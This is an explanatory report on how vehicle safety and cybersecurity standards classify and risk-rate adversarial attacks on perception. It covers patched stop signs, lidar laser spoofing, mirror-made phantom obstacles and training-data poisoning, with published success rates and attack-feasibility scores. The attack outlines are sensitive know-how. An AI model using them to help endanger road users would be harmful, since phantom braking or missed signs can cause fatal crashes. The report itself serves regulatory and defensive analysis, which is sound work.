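# How vehicle safety and cybersecurity rules treat attacks on perception

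## What is an adversarial attack on vehicle perception, and how do vehicles get approved?

An adversarial attack on vehicle perception, or perception attack, is a deliberate act that makes a vehicle's sensors or recognition software misread its surroundings. The attacker does not need to touch the vehicle. Sticking a printed pattern on a road sign or aiming a laser at a passing car's sensor can make the car's software miss a sign or detect an obstacle that isn't there. The software then plans the car's movements based on that error.

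Lawmakers and engineers wrote most vehicle rules to address other dangers, such as brakes that wear out, electronics that fail and, more recently, hackers who get into a car's computers. To see where perception attacks fit into those rules, a reader needs to know how a car turns sensor readings into braking and steering, and who decides whether a manufacturer may sell it.

### From sensor to brakes

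A camera gives a flat but detailed image and is the sensor that reads road signs. Radar sends out radio waves and measures distance and speed, even in fog and rain, though its picture is coarse. Lidar (light detection and ranging) fires pulses of infrared laser light and times their echoes. Light travels at a known speed *c*, so if an echo returns after time *t*, the object is *ct*/2 away. For a car 5 metres ahead, *t* is about 33 billionths of a second. The lidar repeats this measurement in many directions to build a "point cloud", a three-dimensional picture made of dots.

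*SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a literature review whose title stands for "systematisation of knowledge", divides the steps after sensing into perception, planning and control. Perception software finds and labels objects in the sensor data. Planning software works out where the vehicle is, predicts how other road users will move and picks a path. Control software turns that path into commands for steering, acceleration and braking. Each stage treats the previous stage's output as correct, so an early mistake can affect how the vehicle brakes.

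The attack happens in the perception stage. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) describes this stage in Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system. Apollo first uses a map to discard lidar points that lie off the road. It sorts the remaining points within 60 metres into a grid of 512 by 512 cells and computes eight values for each cell, such as the number of points and the height of the highest point. A neural network trained on examples to recognise obstacles then estimates the probability that each cell belongs to one. The software groups the cells that score above 0.5 into candidate objects, drops the weak candidates, draws a box around each of the others and tracks the boxes from scan to scan to estimate their speed. The planner then decides whether to stop, yield or change lane.

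Many vehicles combine several sensors, which engineers call sensor fusion, so a false reading from one can be checked against the others. This protection is limited because attackers can also target the logic that settles disagreements between sensors, as Khan and colleagues point out. Some software also acts without waiting for the sensors to agree. According to *MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026), driving software on real vehicles brakes for any obstacle that the lidar places in the planned path.

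### Four routes of attack

The plainest route is to change an object in the world, for instance with a patch on a sign or on the road surface. Often the changed object is an adversarial example, meaning an input designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. In the textbook form, the attacker starts from an ordinary input *x* and looks for the closest altered input *x′* that makes the model *M* give a chosen wrong answer *y′*:

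minimise ‖*x* − *x′*‖ subject to *M*(*x′*) = *y′*

Here ‖*x* − *x′*‖ measures the size of the change. An attacker can adjust every pixel of a digital image, but on a real road they control only the surface of one object. Its distance and angle from the camera keep changing, so they have to search for a single pattern that works across many views. Yan and Yin (2025) stress in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* that adversarial examples mainly threaten models that are already trained and in use.

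An attacker can also send a false signal to a sensor. If the sensor processes the signal as real, the attack is called spoofing. An attacker can spoof a lidar with well-timed laser pulses, a radar with imitation radio signals, or a satellite-navigation receiver with forged broadcasts. Cruder attacks blind the sensor with a strong signal.

An attacker can also alter data inside the vehicle, by getting malicious software into the car or the sensor itself and changing the readings after the sensor has taken them. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), a study of malware hidden in lidars, contrasts this with older attacks, in which the attacker stays outside the sensor and has to keep interacting with it for as long as the deception lasts.

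The last route is poisoning, in which an attacker adds doctored examples to the recognition model's training data before the car is built. Every vehicle that runs the model then has the resulting flaw.

Some attacks are hard to classify. *Seeing is Deceiving (2025)* demonstrated that a flat mirror can redirect a lidar's own beams so that a false object appears, without any tampering with hardware. The paper's full title includes the word "spoofing", but the attacker sends no false signal. As Bouferroum and colleagues note, each point in the false object is a real measurement of the sensor's own pulse, taken along a path bent by the mirror. The mirror is best classed as a changed object, and a rule that covered only false signals would not cover it.

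Neither changing an object nor sending a false signal requires breaking into the vehicle's computers, which matters a great deal for the law. Aaryan and Zhou (2026) make the same distinction in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?*, a survey of attacks that exploit heat. Their physical attacker, who might hold up a board of warm bulbs to fool a thermal camera, needs no access to the vehicle's computers, while their software attacker already runs a program on them. Cybersecurity rules fit the software attacker best, because there is an intrusion to prevent, detect and repair. A patch on a sign involves no intrusion, and nothing has failed either, since the camera recorded the sign exactly as it was. At first sight, then, the attack seems to be outside both cybersecurity rules, which were written for intruders, and safety rules, which were written for faults.

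### A stop sign and a phantom obstacle

Suppose someone has stuck a printed patch on the stop sign at a junction. A human driver can still see that it is a stop sign, but an approaching car's camera software doesn't detect it, so the planner doesn't trigger braking and the car drives into the junction.

The idea comes from a well-known 2017 study, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, which appeared at a conference in 2018. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and made a sign classifier misread it in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. They had built the classifiers themselves and did not test a production car.

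Fooling a classifier is not enough by itself to cause a crash. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a review of 121 papers on sensor attacks, traces each attack from the sensor to the vehicle's behaviour and lists the conditions it has to meet along the way. For example, hiding a sign works only if the car has no map data showing the sign. Commercial systems have also proved harder to fool than research models. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested sign-hiding attacks on four production models, and 28 of 30 combinations failed, though the other two worked every time.

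Suppose a car with a lidar is driving on an open road. A roadside device fires laser pulses into the lidar, timed to look like echoes from something close ahead. The software reports an obstacle that isn't there, and the car brakes hard, perhaps with another vehicle right behind it.

Cao and colleagues showed in 2019 that a laser alone is not enough to create a false obstacle. Their equipment could place false points across only about 8 degrees of the lidar's horizontal view, and Apollo's neural network did not report an obstacle when they injected simple shapes such as a wall. They then searched mathematically for arrangements of points that the network would accept. A standard search produced an obstacle about 5 metres ahead in 30% of attempts, and an improved search did so in around 75%. The false obstacle triggered emergency braking when they fed it into Apollo's simulator with recorded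 driving data.

Evidence on whether the attack would work on a real road is mixed. Zhang and colleagues judge that creating a phantom closer than 5 metres remains difficult against modern lidars. They consider a moving phantom further away more practical, because the car's prediction software can extend its path until it seems to cut in front. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tested the attack outside the laboratory in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, a 2025 conference paper. They injected more than a thousand false points into the lidar of a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h. This method depends on knowing when the lidar will fire, and recent lidars defeat it by randomising their timing. The team's removal attack, which hides real objects, held up better. At 60 km/h, it succeeded at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, roughly its braking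 distance.

Better lidars do not fully solve the problem, because a mirror can produce a phantom obstacle without any injected pulse. Bouferroum and colleagues report that the materials cost tens of dollars. In their simulations, an undefended vehicle stopped for the phantom, and the car behind ran into the vehicle.

The two examples also cause opposite errors. The patch hides something from the car, so it fails to stop, while the laser makes the car detect something that isn't there, so it stops when it should not. A test for one therefore doesn't cover the other, and a design change that makes a car slower to brake for doubtful objects may help against the laser but make the car less safe in other situations.

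### Levels of automation

How much a perception attack matters depends on whether a person is watching the road. SAE International, an engineering society that writes technical standards, sorts vehicles into six levels of automation, and regulators around the world use its terms. The Star's *UN* (2024), a news report on UN rule-making, describes Levels 2 to 5 much as the table does.

| Level | What the vehicle does | What the person does |
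|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns or intervenes briefly at most | Drives |
| 1 | Steers, or controls speed | Drives and does the rest |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road at all times |
| 3 | Drives when the system is on | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | Drives within set limits, such as one city | Need not stand ready within those limits |
| 5 | Drives anywhere | Nothing |

Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, and the human remains responsible. At Level 3 and above, an automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task under at least some conditions. Those conditions, meaning the roads, speeds and weather the system was designed for, are its operational design domain.

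At Level 2, an attentive driver can notice the stop sign and brake. The driver is much less likely to be able to respond to the phantom obstacle, because the hard braking may be over before they understand it. At Level 4, there may be nobody in the driver's seat, so any protection has to be in the vehicle.

### Permission before sale, or a promise

In Europe and many other places, a manufacturer must get an authority's permission for a vehicle design before selling the vehicle. This permission is called type approval. To get it, the manufacturer shows that the design meets the rules. A technical service, a testing organisation designated by the authority, examines the evidence and tests sample vehicles or parts. Regulation 2018/858 sets out the procedure in the European Union. The European Commission proposes EU vehicle legislation and works out much of its technical detail, while national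 authorities issue the approvals. China also requires government permission before sale.

The United States relies on self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that a vehicle meets federal standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve vehicles in advance, but it tests them and investigates defects afterwards, and it can order a recall.

Under type approval, someone outside the company could test a vehicle against perception attacks before it is sold, for example by aiming a laser at its lidar, if the rules required it. The United States uses self-certification, which includes no such outside test before sale. An American requirement would have to come from a federal standard that manufacturers must meet, or from a defect investigation once vehicles are on the road.

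### Standards, regulations and the bodies behind them

A voluntary standard describes what experts agree is good practice. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes many for vehicles, some jointly with SAE. Ignoring a standard is not in itself illegal, but a regulation is law, and a manufacturer that ignores one may lose the right to sell its vehicles.

America's Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards and China's mandatory national standards are both legally binding, even though they are called "standards". China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology said it was speeding up work on mandatory standards for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

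Much of the world's vehicle law originates at the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), a UN Economic Commission for Europe body in Geneva. WP.29 works under two treaties, and the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) describes how. Under the 1958 agreement, WP.29 adopts UN regulations by qualified majority. A new regulation enters into force unless a blocking minority of member countries objects within six months. Countries that apply the regulation recognise one another's approvals, so a manufacturer approved in one can sell in the others. The EU then incorporates these regulations into its law, either as requirements for type approval or as alternatives to its own rules.

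The United States, Canada and China are outside the 1958 agreement and use the 1998 agreement instead, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Under the 1998 agreement, WP.29 adopts global technical regulations by consensus, and these carry no mutual recognition. NHTSA leads the American delegation, according to the law firm Sidley's briefing *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A global technical regulation does not bind manufacturers until a country writes it into domestic law, and the country can then enforce it through type approval or self-certification. In June 2026 WP.29 adopted both a UN regulation under the 1958 agreement and a global technical regulation under the 1998 agreement for automated driving. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a guide from the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, describes them as a common set of technical requirements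 with two legal pathways.

Voluntary standards get their force less formally. Regulations sometimes cite a standard, but more often they set a broad duty and leave the method open, and manufacturers follow a standard to help show the authority that they have met the duty. For example, UN Regulation 155 requires a manufacturer to run a cybersecurity management system (CSMS), a set of audited company processes for handling cyber risk, and ISO/SAE 21434 describes how to do that kind of work. Carmakers then write the standard into contracts with their camera and lidar suppliers, so even a supplier that has never dealt with an approval authority has to comply. After an accident, a court may also look to a published standard when judging whether the company followed recognised good practice.

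## Is a deliberately misleading input a safety problem or a cybersecurity problem?

Three engineering standards cover most of what can go wrong with a car's electronics. ISO 26262 deals with faults, ISO 21448 with systems that work as built but still misjudge the road, and ISO/SAE 21434 with attackers. If a camera misses a stop sign because someone has put a patch on it, the supplier has to decide which standard applies, because each leads to a different kind of analysis, often by a different team. From the wording of the standards, it is fairly clear which one covers a hostile patch, but much less clear which covers the weakness that the patch exploits.

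### What each standard covers

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which means protection against hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems. Engineers look for random hardware failures, such as a memory chip that corrupts a value, and systematic faults, such as a software bug. They assume that the function would be safe if everything worked as specified. A patched sign causes no malfunction, so ISO 26262 does little to address it.

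ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers unreasonable risk caused by the limits of a system that is working as built. Freedom from such risk is called the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). The standard applies to functions that rely on complex sensors and software to understand their surroundings, at automation Levels 1 to 5. It also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as when a driver using Level 2 automation stops watching the road.

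ISO concedes that a gap in a specification could be called a systematic fault, but it kept the two standards separate because the remedies differ. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises this separation because engineers have to keep two sets of activities and documents consistent with each other.

ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), covers the cybersecurity of a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, including their components and interfaces, from concept to scrapping. It prescribes no particular technology. Vicky's Page, a set of online course notes, reproduces the relevant definitions. An attack path is a set of deliberate actions to realise a threat scenario. A weakness is a "defect or characteristic that can lead to undesirable behaviour", and it counts as a vulnerability if someone can exploit it as part of an attack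 path.

Those definitions don't require the attacker to break into a computer, but a threat scenario must compromise some property of an asset, such as its integrity. Whether a patch does this depends on what counts as the asset. The patch leaves the integrity of the camera image intact but corrupts the list of detected objects or the sign-reading function. ISO/SAE defines an asset as an object that has value or contributes to value, which is broad enough to include the list or the function.

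### Feature abuse and cybersecurity threats

Both the 2019 and 2022 versions of ISO 21448 exclude feature abuse and cybersecurity threats, but only the 2022 version lists both exclusions in its scope clause. The 2019 version was a publicly available specification, a preliminary kind of standard, and its British edition is BSI's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019). Its scope clause excluded feature abuse, which it described as "intentional alteration to the system operation", and its introduction stated that the document did not address security. In 2022 ISO moved the security exclusion into the scope clause and reworded feature abuse as deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use.

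The term "feature abuse" suits a driver who rigs the steering wheel so that the car detects hands on it. It poorly describes a patch on a sign, because someone who tampers with a sign isn't using the system. The relevant exclusion is therefore the one for cybersecurity threats, a phrase that does not appear in the standard's list of definitions.

ISO (2022) comes closest to a definition in a table in its introduction, which assigns causes of hazards to standards. It assigns attacks that exploit "vehicle security vulnerabilities" to ISO/SAE 21434, and the effects of the vehicle's surroundings, including "passive infrastructure", to ISO 21448 and several other standards. A road sign is passive infrastructure, so a sign with a misleading patch on it fits both rows. Which row applies depends on whether a blind spot in a neural network counts as a security vulnerability. Under ISO/SAE's broad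 definition, it does if an attacker can exploit it.

### Triggering conditions and the four scenario areas

SOTIF analysis begins with a functional insufficiency, which is either an insufficiency of specification or a performance insufficiency. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in the designers' requirements. ISO's example is an uncommon road sign left out of the specification. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a sensor's range.

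A performance insufficiency does no harm until a triggering condition, meaning a specific condition of a driving scenario, activates it and sets off a hazardous reaction. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The classifier's low accuracy is the performance insufficiency, and whatever led to the mistake is the triggering condition.

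In the patched stop sign example, the patch would be the triggering condition, and the classifier's sensitivity to such patterns would be the insufficiency. Neither definition mentions intent, so the definitions alone would cover the patch. Only the scope clause excludes it.

ISO also sorts driving scenarios into areas by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) numbers the areas as follows.

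| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

In the 2019 text, engineers try to shrink Area 2, the known hazardous scenarios, and Area 3, the unknown ones. They deal with Area 2 by improving the function or restricting its use. They search Area 3 as far as a reasonable effort allows, and each hazardous scenario they find moves into Area 2. A published patch design is in Area 2 for any manufacturer that has read the paper. Designs nobody has thought of yet are in Area 3, and attackers can search for them too.

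### Five objects at a junction

Suppose the camera software misreads each of the following in turn.

| Object | Purpose of whoever made it | Standard that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Faded stop sign | None; it aged | ISO 21448 |
| Random graffiti on the sign | To paint, with no thought of cars | ISO 21448 |
| Advertisement showing a stop sign | To sell something | ISO 21448 |
| Prank sticker | To amuse, perhaps by confusing cars | Either |
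| Optimised patch | To make cars miss the sign | ISO/SAE 21434 |

A faded sign is easy to classify as a safety problem under ISO 21448, because nobody acted to cause it. Graffiti is a deliberate act, but it also falls under ISO 21448, because an attack path consists of deliberate actions aimed at a threat scenario and the painter had no such aim.

The advertisement shows that even a picture made to deceive can be an ordinary SOTIF matter. The 2019 text gives a similar example, an optical-illusion drawing of a child running into the road, used in some places to alert drivers. The drawing is meant to fool human eyes, but it can also make a vision system detect a child who isn't there. The text suggests countering this with radar and with optical flow, which analyzes how the image shifts as the car moves. If an advertiser learns that cars brake for its poster and leaves it up anyway, the definitions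 don't make clear whether the poster is a safety problem or a cybersecurity problem.

A sticker placed as a prank is the hardest case, because either standard could cover it, depending on what the prankster intended. ISO's table places foreseeable misuse by "other road participants" under ISO 21448, but the definition of misuse excludes any use of the system that is intended to cause harm. A prankster who only wants to see a car brake may intend no harm, so the sticker could still count as misuse. ISO/SAE 21434 describes adversaries as having "malicious intent", which a prankster may also lack, but its definition of damage requires only an adverse consequence for a road user, such as a needless emergency stop.

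The optimised patch fits the definition of an attack path, and the exclusion in ISO 21448 also suggests that it is a cybersecurity problem. But the patch alone doesn't determine the classification. A manufacturer could print the same patch and drive a prototype past it to inject a potential triggering condition, which is a standard SOTIF method.

*Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (2024) describes an attack in which someone sticks a fallen leaf to a sign at a spot where it makes the classifier err. An investigator could not easily tell whether a person or the wind had put it there. The misreading falls under ISO 21448 if it was the wind and ISO/SAE 21434 if it was a person, although the leaf, the weakness in the model and the crash are the same in both cases. The paper contrasts leaves with stickers, which are plainly human-made, but as the graffiti shows, a human-made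 mark need not be hostile.

### The case for each answer

The argument for treating a deliberately misleading input as a cybersecurity problem is that an attacker can make a rare input common. SOTIF engineers measure risk by the probability and severity of harm, and they may support a safety claim with a long test drive or accident statistics. If a pattern that defeats the sign classifier appeared by chance on one sign in a billion, a test fleet would probably never encounter it, and the probability of harm would look negligible. But if an attacker prints the pattern and sticks it up at a busy junction, every passing car with that classifier encounters it. ISO/SAE 21434 avoids this problem by using attack feasibility, meaning how easy the attack is to carry out, instead of probability. It also requires companies to keep watching for new vulnerabilities after the car is on sale, which helps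 because attackers change their methods.

This argument is convincing for the optimised patch, but it doesn't apply to the graffiti or the advertisement, which can expose the same blind spot without an attacker. A company that left the blind spot to its cybersecurity team might never test for those cases.

The case for SOTIF is that the weakness lies in the perception system itself. There is no intrusion to block, so the repair is usually a better classifier or a second sensor. ISO's introduction lists a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input among the causes of hazard, and describes such causes as particularly relevant to machine learning. The 2019 text includes interference from other radars and lidars among possible triggering events, which is an unintentional counterpart to the laser phantom.

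Under the 2019 text, engineers could not accept a triggering event just because its overall probability was low. They also had to rule out any scenario in which a particular vehicle behaves unacceptably in a systematic way, such as a structure that always makes it brake too hard. An adversarial patch that works on every passing car would fail that test, which weakens the objection about probability. But someone first has to find the patch, and SOTIF analysis doesn't require engineers to think like an opponent who will study their fix and design around it. ISO has also excluded cybersecurity threats from the standard.

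Yan and Yin treat adversarial examples as a security risk, but devote a section of their survey to the connection with SOTIF. Only joint treatment, in which both teams work on the same weakness, handles all five objects and the leaf. Engineers design the car before anyone has made the sticker, so they can't sort future objects by their makers' motives. Joint treatment does take more work. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* already describes keeping two frameworks in step as laborious, and this would add another. Each team may also leave a weakness to the other unless the company names an owner for it.

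ISO/SAE 21434 requires companies to set up communication channels between cybersecurity and related disciplines, for example to exchange information about threats and hazards. It lists information technology security, functional safety and privacy as examples of these disciplines, but not safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), the one closest to perception attacks.

### How a joint analysis works

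Shimizu, Suzuki and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack*, argued that neither standard adequately covered sensor attacks, because ISO's 2019 specification left out security and ISO/SAE 21434 did not address specific attacks. The second objection is weaker, since a standard can cover an attack without naming it. Their method is still a good example of what joint safety and security work involves.

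They began with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety method that looks for dangerous interactions between parts even when no part has failed. They applied it to a car with automatic emergency braking that used radar, cameras and lidar. They wrote five safety constraints, including one requiring the car to brake within a set time when an object ahead comes within a set distance. They then listed 21 control actions that could break a constraint, such as braking too late, and derived 15 hazard scenarios. These steps were ordinary safety analysis. To add security, they collected known sensor attacks, sorted them into 11 types by effect and matched them to the causes of the hazards. This produced 102 attack scenarios. In one, an adversarial patch stops the camera from detecting a pedestrian, and the car doesn't brake.

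The team then built a simulator that compares the braking command the car computes from its sensors with the command it would compute from the true positions and speeds. In one test, a pedestrian stepped out from behind parked vehicles while a device ahead jammed the radar of a car travelling at 25 km/h. Using radar alone, the car detected the pedestrian too late and hit them, but it stopped in time when it also used the camera.

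Another test compared rules for confirming that an object is real. Requiring 2 detections in 2 sensing periods led to fewer crashes under jamming than requiring 9 in 12, but the car sometimes braked too early. A safety team worried about false alarms might well choose the slower rule without knowing that it leads to more crashes under jamming.

All three worked evaluations used radar jamming, so the study identified patch attacks as a danger without evaluating one. The method shows what happens if an attack succeeds but not how feasible the attack is, and a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) under ISO/SAE 21434 has to rate that feasibility.

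ISO was already aware of the idea of combining the two kinds of analysis. The bibliography of its 2022 standard includes a 2018 paper by Sabaliauskaite and colleagues on integrating safety and security analysis for autonomous vehicles, also using STPA.

### Whether the next editions will move the boundary

Both standards are due for a second edition, and neither revision shows signs of changing the boundary between safety and cybersecurity. Work on the new edition of ISO 21448 began in October 2025 in ISO's functional safety working group, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. It had reached the working-draft stage by July 2026. The scope in ISO's project entry, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, still excludes cybersecurity threats and feature abuse in the same words as in 2022. This is weak evidence about the final text, since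 an early entry may carry over the old scope.

In *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434* (2025), Krzeszewski, who co-convenes the joint ISO and SAE working group responsible for the standard, listed "no change in scope or structure" among the fundamental decisions. The group plans more guidance on threat analysis from a supplier's viewpoint and on working with only partial information about the vehicle, which could help a camera maker that doesn't know how a carmaker will use its detections. The new edition will also incorporate a technical report on cybersecurity verification and validation, which HORIBA MIRA's *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (2025) described as close to a ballot. Krzeszewski expected development to start in 2026 and take at least three years, so the edition is unlikely to appear before 2029.

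## How is the risk of a perception attack assessed under ISO/SAE 21434?

A hostile patch counts as a cybersecurity threat, so a company that follows ISO/SAE 21434 has to assess it in a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). UN Regulation 155 separately requires a risk assessment for type approval. *A Risk Assessment Framework Based on Fuzzy Logic for Automotive Systems* (Merola, Bernardeschi and Lami, 2024) sets out the steps of a TARA. Analysts identify the assets and the harm that compromising them could cause, describe the threats, rate the impact, work out the attack paths and rate how feasible each path is. They then combine impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5 and decide how to respond to the risk.

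The standard prescribes these steps but not the methods, and its annexes give only examples. Two teams can therefore follow it correctly and reach different risk ratings for the same patch.

### Finding the asset when only the road has changed

The analysis starts with an item, which ISO/SAE defines as the electronic equipment and software that carry out one vehicle function, such as braking. For the patched stop sign, the item consists of the camera, recognition software, planner and brake controller that together stop the car at junctions. The sign is not part of the item because it is outside the vehicle, even though it is the only thing the attacker touches.

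The asset has to be something in the car. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) identifies three that matter for perception: the sensor data, the behaviour of the neural network and the perception outputs. It lists a crafted object in the scene as a threat to the sensor data. It lists a nearly identical attack, a sticker that makes the road look empty to the network, as a threat to the perception outputs.

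Perception outputs are the better choice of asset for the patch attack, because the patch corrupts the list of detected objects but leaves the camera image intact. The laser attack also compromises the integrity of the sensor data, because it adds points to the point cloud where there is no object.

Analysts can also overlook an attack's entry point. In *Cybersecurity Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment for Intelligent Connected Vehicles*, Xie and Wang (2026) analyze a Bluetooth key by looking for attack paths that start at communication interfaces and at the controls people use, such as the diagnostic port or a USB socket. A team that applied this procedure to a braking function could easily leave out the camera lens, because a lens is neither a communication interface nor a control.

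### Damage, threat and attack path

A damage scenario describes the harm to a road user. The damage scenario for the patch is a collision with crossing traffic, and for the laser it is a rear-end collision.

Analysts rate the safety, financial, operational and privacy impacts of each damage scenario as negligible, moderate, major or severe. A severe safety impact means life-threatening or fatal injuries. Either crash could kill someone at ordinary road speeds, so both are severe here, though a team considering only slow traffic might rate the phantom obstacle as major.

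The threat scenario describes what has to go wrong inside the car. In a perception attack, the list of detected objects loses its integrity because it omits a stop sign or includes an obstacle that doesn't exist. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026), a guide to rating attacks on chips and debug ports, advises analysts to describe the attacker's technique in the attack path rather than in the threat scenario. This works well for perception too, because a printed patch, a projected image and malware in the camera can all remove the same sign from the list, which makes them three attack paths to one threat scenario.

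In a rough attack path for the patch, the attacker obtains a sign-recognition model, searches for a pattern that defeats it from many angles, prints the pattern and sticks it on a sign. For the laser, the attacker studies a lidar of the same type as the target's, builds a device that fires pulses in time with it, finds an arrangement of points that the software accepts as an obstacle, and aims the device at a passing car.

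### Rating how feasible the attack is

The attack-potential method is one of three that the standard gives as examples. It scores five things the attacker needs. More points mean a harder attack and therefore a lower feasibility rating. Breier and Hou reproduce the values below. Xie and Wang print the same values, except that they allow three months instead of one for 4 points, which would not change any rating here.

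| Factor | Points | Patch | Laser, built from scratch | Laser, with a published tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 day 0, 1 week 1, 1 month 4, 6 months 17, longer 19 | 4 | 17 | 1 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
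| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke 9 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | | 10 | 34 | 12 |
| Feasibility | 0–13 high, 14–19 medium, 20–24 low, 25 or more very low | High | Very low | High |

The patch takes an expert up to a month to design from published research, and an ordinary printer can print it. The sign stands unattended on a public road, so the window of opportunity is unlimited. The laser takes up to six months to build and tune. The attacker needs some restricted information about the lidar's timing, specialised optical equipment, and a clear line of sight while the car passes.

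All of these levels are judgements, and the result is very sensitive to the estimated design time. If designing the patch took up to six months instead of one, its total would rise from 10 to 23 and its feasibility would drop from high to low. The longer time is a real possibility, given how often sign-hiding attacks failed against the production models that Wang and colleagues tested.

Suppose someone publishes plans for the laser device and software that times the pulses. Someone proficient could follow them and have the device working within a week, without any restricted information. The total falls from 34 to 12, and feasibility rises from very low to high, even though the car has not changed.

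Breier and Hou found the same jump in an attack that uses an electromagnetic pulse to make a chip skip a software check. They scored it at 27 for the first attacker and 11 for someone repeating it. Security evaluators of smart cards rate the discovery of an attack separately from its reuse, but ISO/SAE 21434 does not. Breier and Hou therefore propose rating an attack for someone repeating it, because vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade, which gives a method time to spread.

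Under their rule, a team would rate the laser attack as highly feasible as soon as it was known. This seems right for a lidar with predictable timing, but the rating would be too high for a newer lidar that randomises its pulses, because someone copying the attack would have to solve a problem that the published tool doesn't solve.

The other two example methods could make the patch look almost harmless. One goes by the attacker's route alone and rates a network attack as high, an adjacent one as medium, a local one as low and a physical one as very low. The other borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a widely used scale for software flaws, and multiplies four weights:

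*E* = 8.22 × *V* × *C* × *P* × *U*

The weights represent the attack vector, attack complexity, the privileges the attacker needs and whether a user has to act. For a physical attack, *V* is 0.20 and the other three weights multiply to at most 0.556. *E* therefore cannot exceed 0.91, so a physical attack always counts as very low, the rating for values up to 1.05.

"Physical" is not obviously the right label for an attacker who puts a patch on a sign and never touches the car, but none of the other labels fits better, and an analyst could easily choose it because the literature calls these attacks "physical". *In-depth exploration on ISO/SAE 21434 and its correlations with existing standards* (Costantino, De Vincenzi and Matteucci) cites earlier work showing that the three methods are not equivalent or interchangeable. Of the three, only the attack-potential method takes account of what the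 attacker has to do in a perception attack.

### From ratings to a risk value

Merola and colleagues reproduce the standard's example matrix for combining the two ratings.

| Feasibility | Negligible impact | Moderate impact | Major impact | Severe impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A company can use a formula instead, such as:

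risk = 1 + impact × feasibility

If severe impact and high feasibility each count as 2 and very low feasibility counts as 0, the patch scores 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, the maximum. The laser scores 1 + 2 × 0 = 1 if built from scratch, but 5 with the published tool. The matrix gives the same results, except that the laser built from scratch gets a 2.

If the team had labelled the patch a physical attack and used one of the simpler feasibility methods, its risk value in the matrix would have been 2 instead of 5.

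When several paths lead to the same threat scenario, the standard gives the example of rating the scenario by the most feasible one. An attacker can also create the phantom obstacle with a mirror. If a proficient person could set up a published mirror attack within a week using ordinary materials, and had the same moderate window of opportunity, the path would score 1 + 3 + 0 + 4 + 0 = 8. That is high feasibility, which would put the threat scenario at risk 5 even before anyone published a laser tool. The crash has so far happened only in simulation, and a team might reasonably want a road test before relying on that figure. A lidar maker that defended only against lasers could leave the overall risk unchanged.

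### Reuse, transfer and location

The method is poorly suited to a patch that many people can copy. Once a working design is online, a layman can print it in an afternoon without special knowledge or equipment. The attack potential total drops from 10 to 0, but the feasibility rating stays the same because it was already high. The impact rating doesn't change either, because the damage scenario describes one crash and the scale doesn't account for how many cars share the classifier.

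Breier and Hou deal with a similar problem in hardware by asking whether an attack affects one unit or extends to others. They use the answer to decide how much evidence a company needs before it can claim that an attack is difficult, but they don't add it to the risk value. If the impact is major or severe and the attack extends beyond one unit, they require test results from hardware and software representative of production. An adversarial patch that works on every car with the same camera would meet both conditions.

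Another difficulty is that the rating depends on whether the patch transfers, meaning that it also fools models other than the one it was designed on. If it does, the attacker can design it on a freely available model and needs no inside knowledge of the car. Otherwise, the attacker may need the carmaker's own model, which could raise the knowledge score from 0 to 11. That would raise the patch's total from 10 points to 21 and lower its feasibility rating from high to low.

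Analysts cannot tell from the car's design whether patches made on other models will work against the product, so they have to test them. Until they have done so, a sensible default is to follow Breier and Hou's advice on secrecy, which is to treat knowledge as public unless there is evidence that the attacker needs controlled information and could not recover it from a purchased unit.

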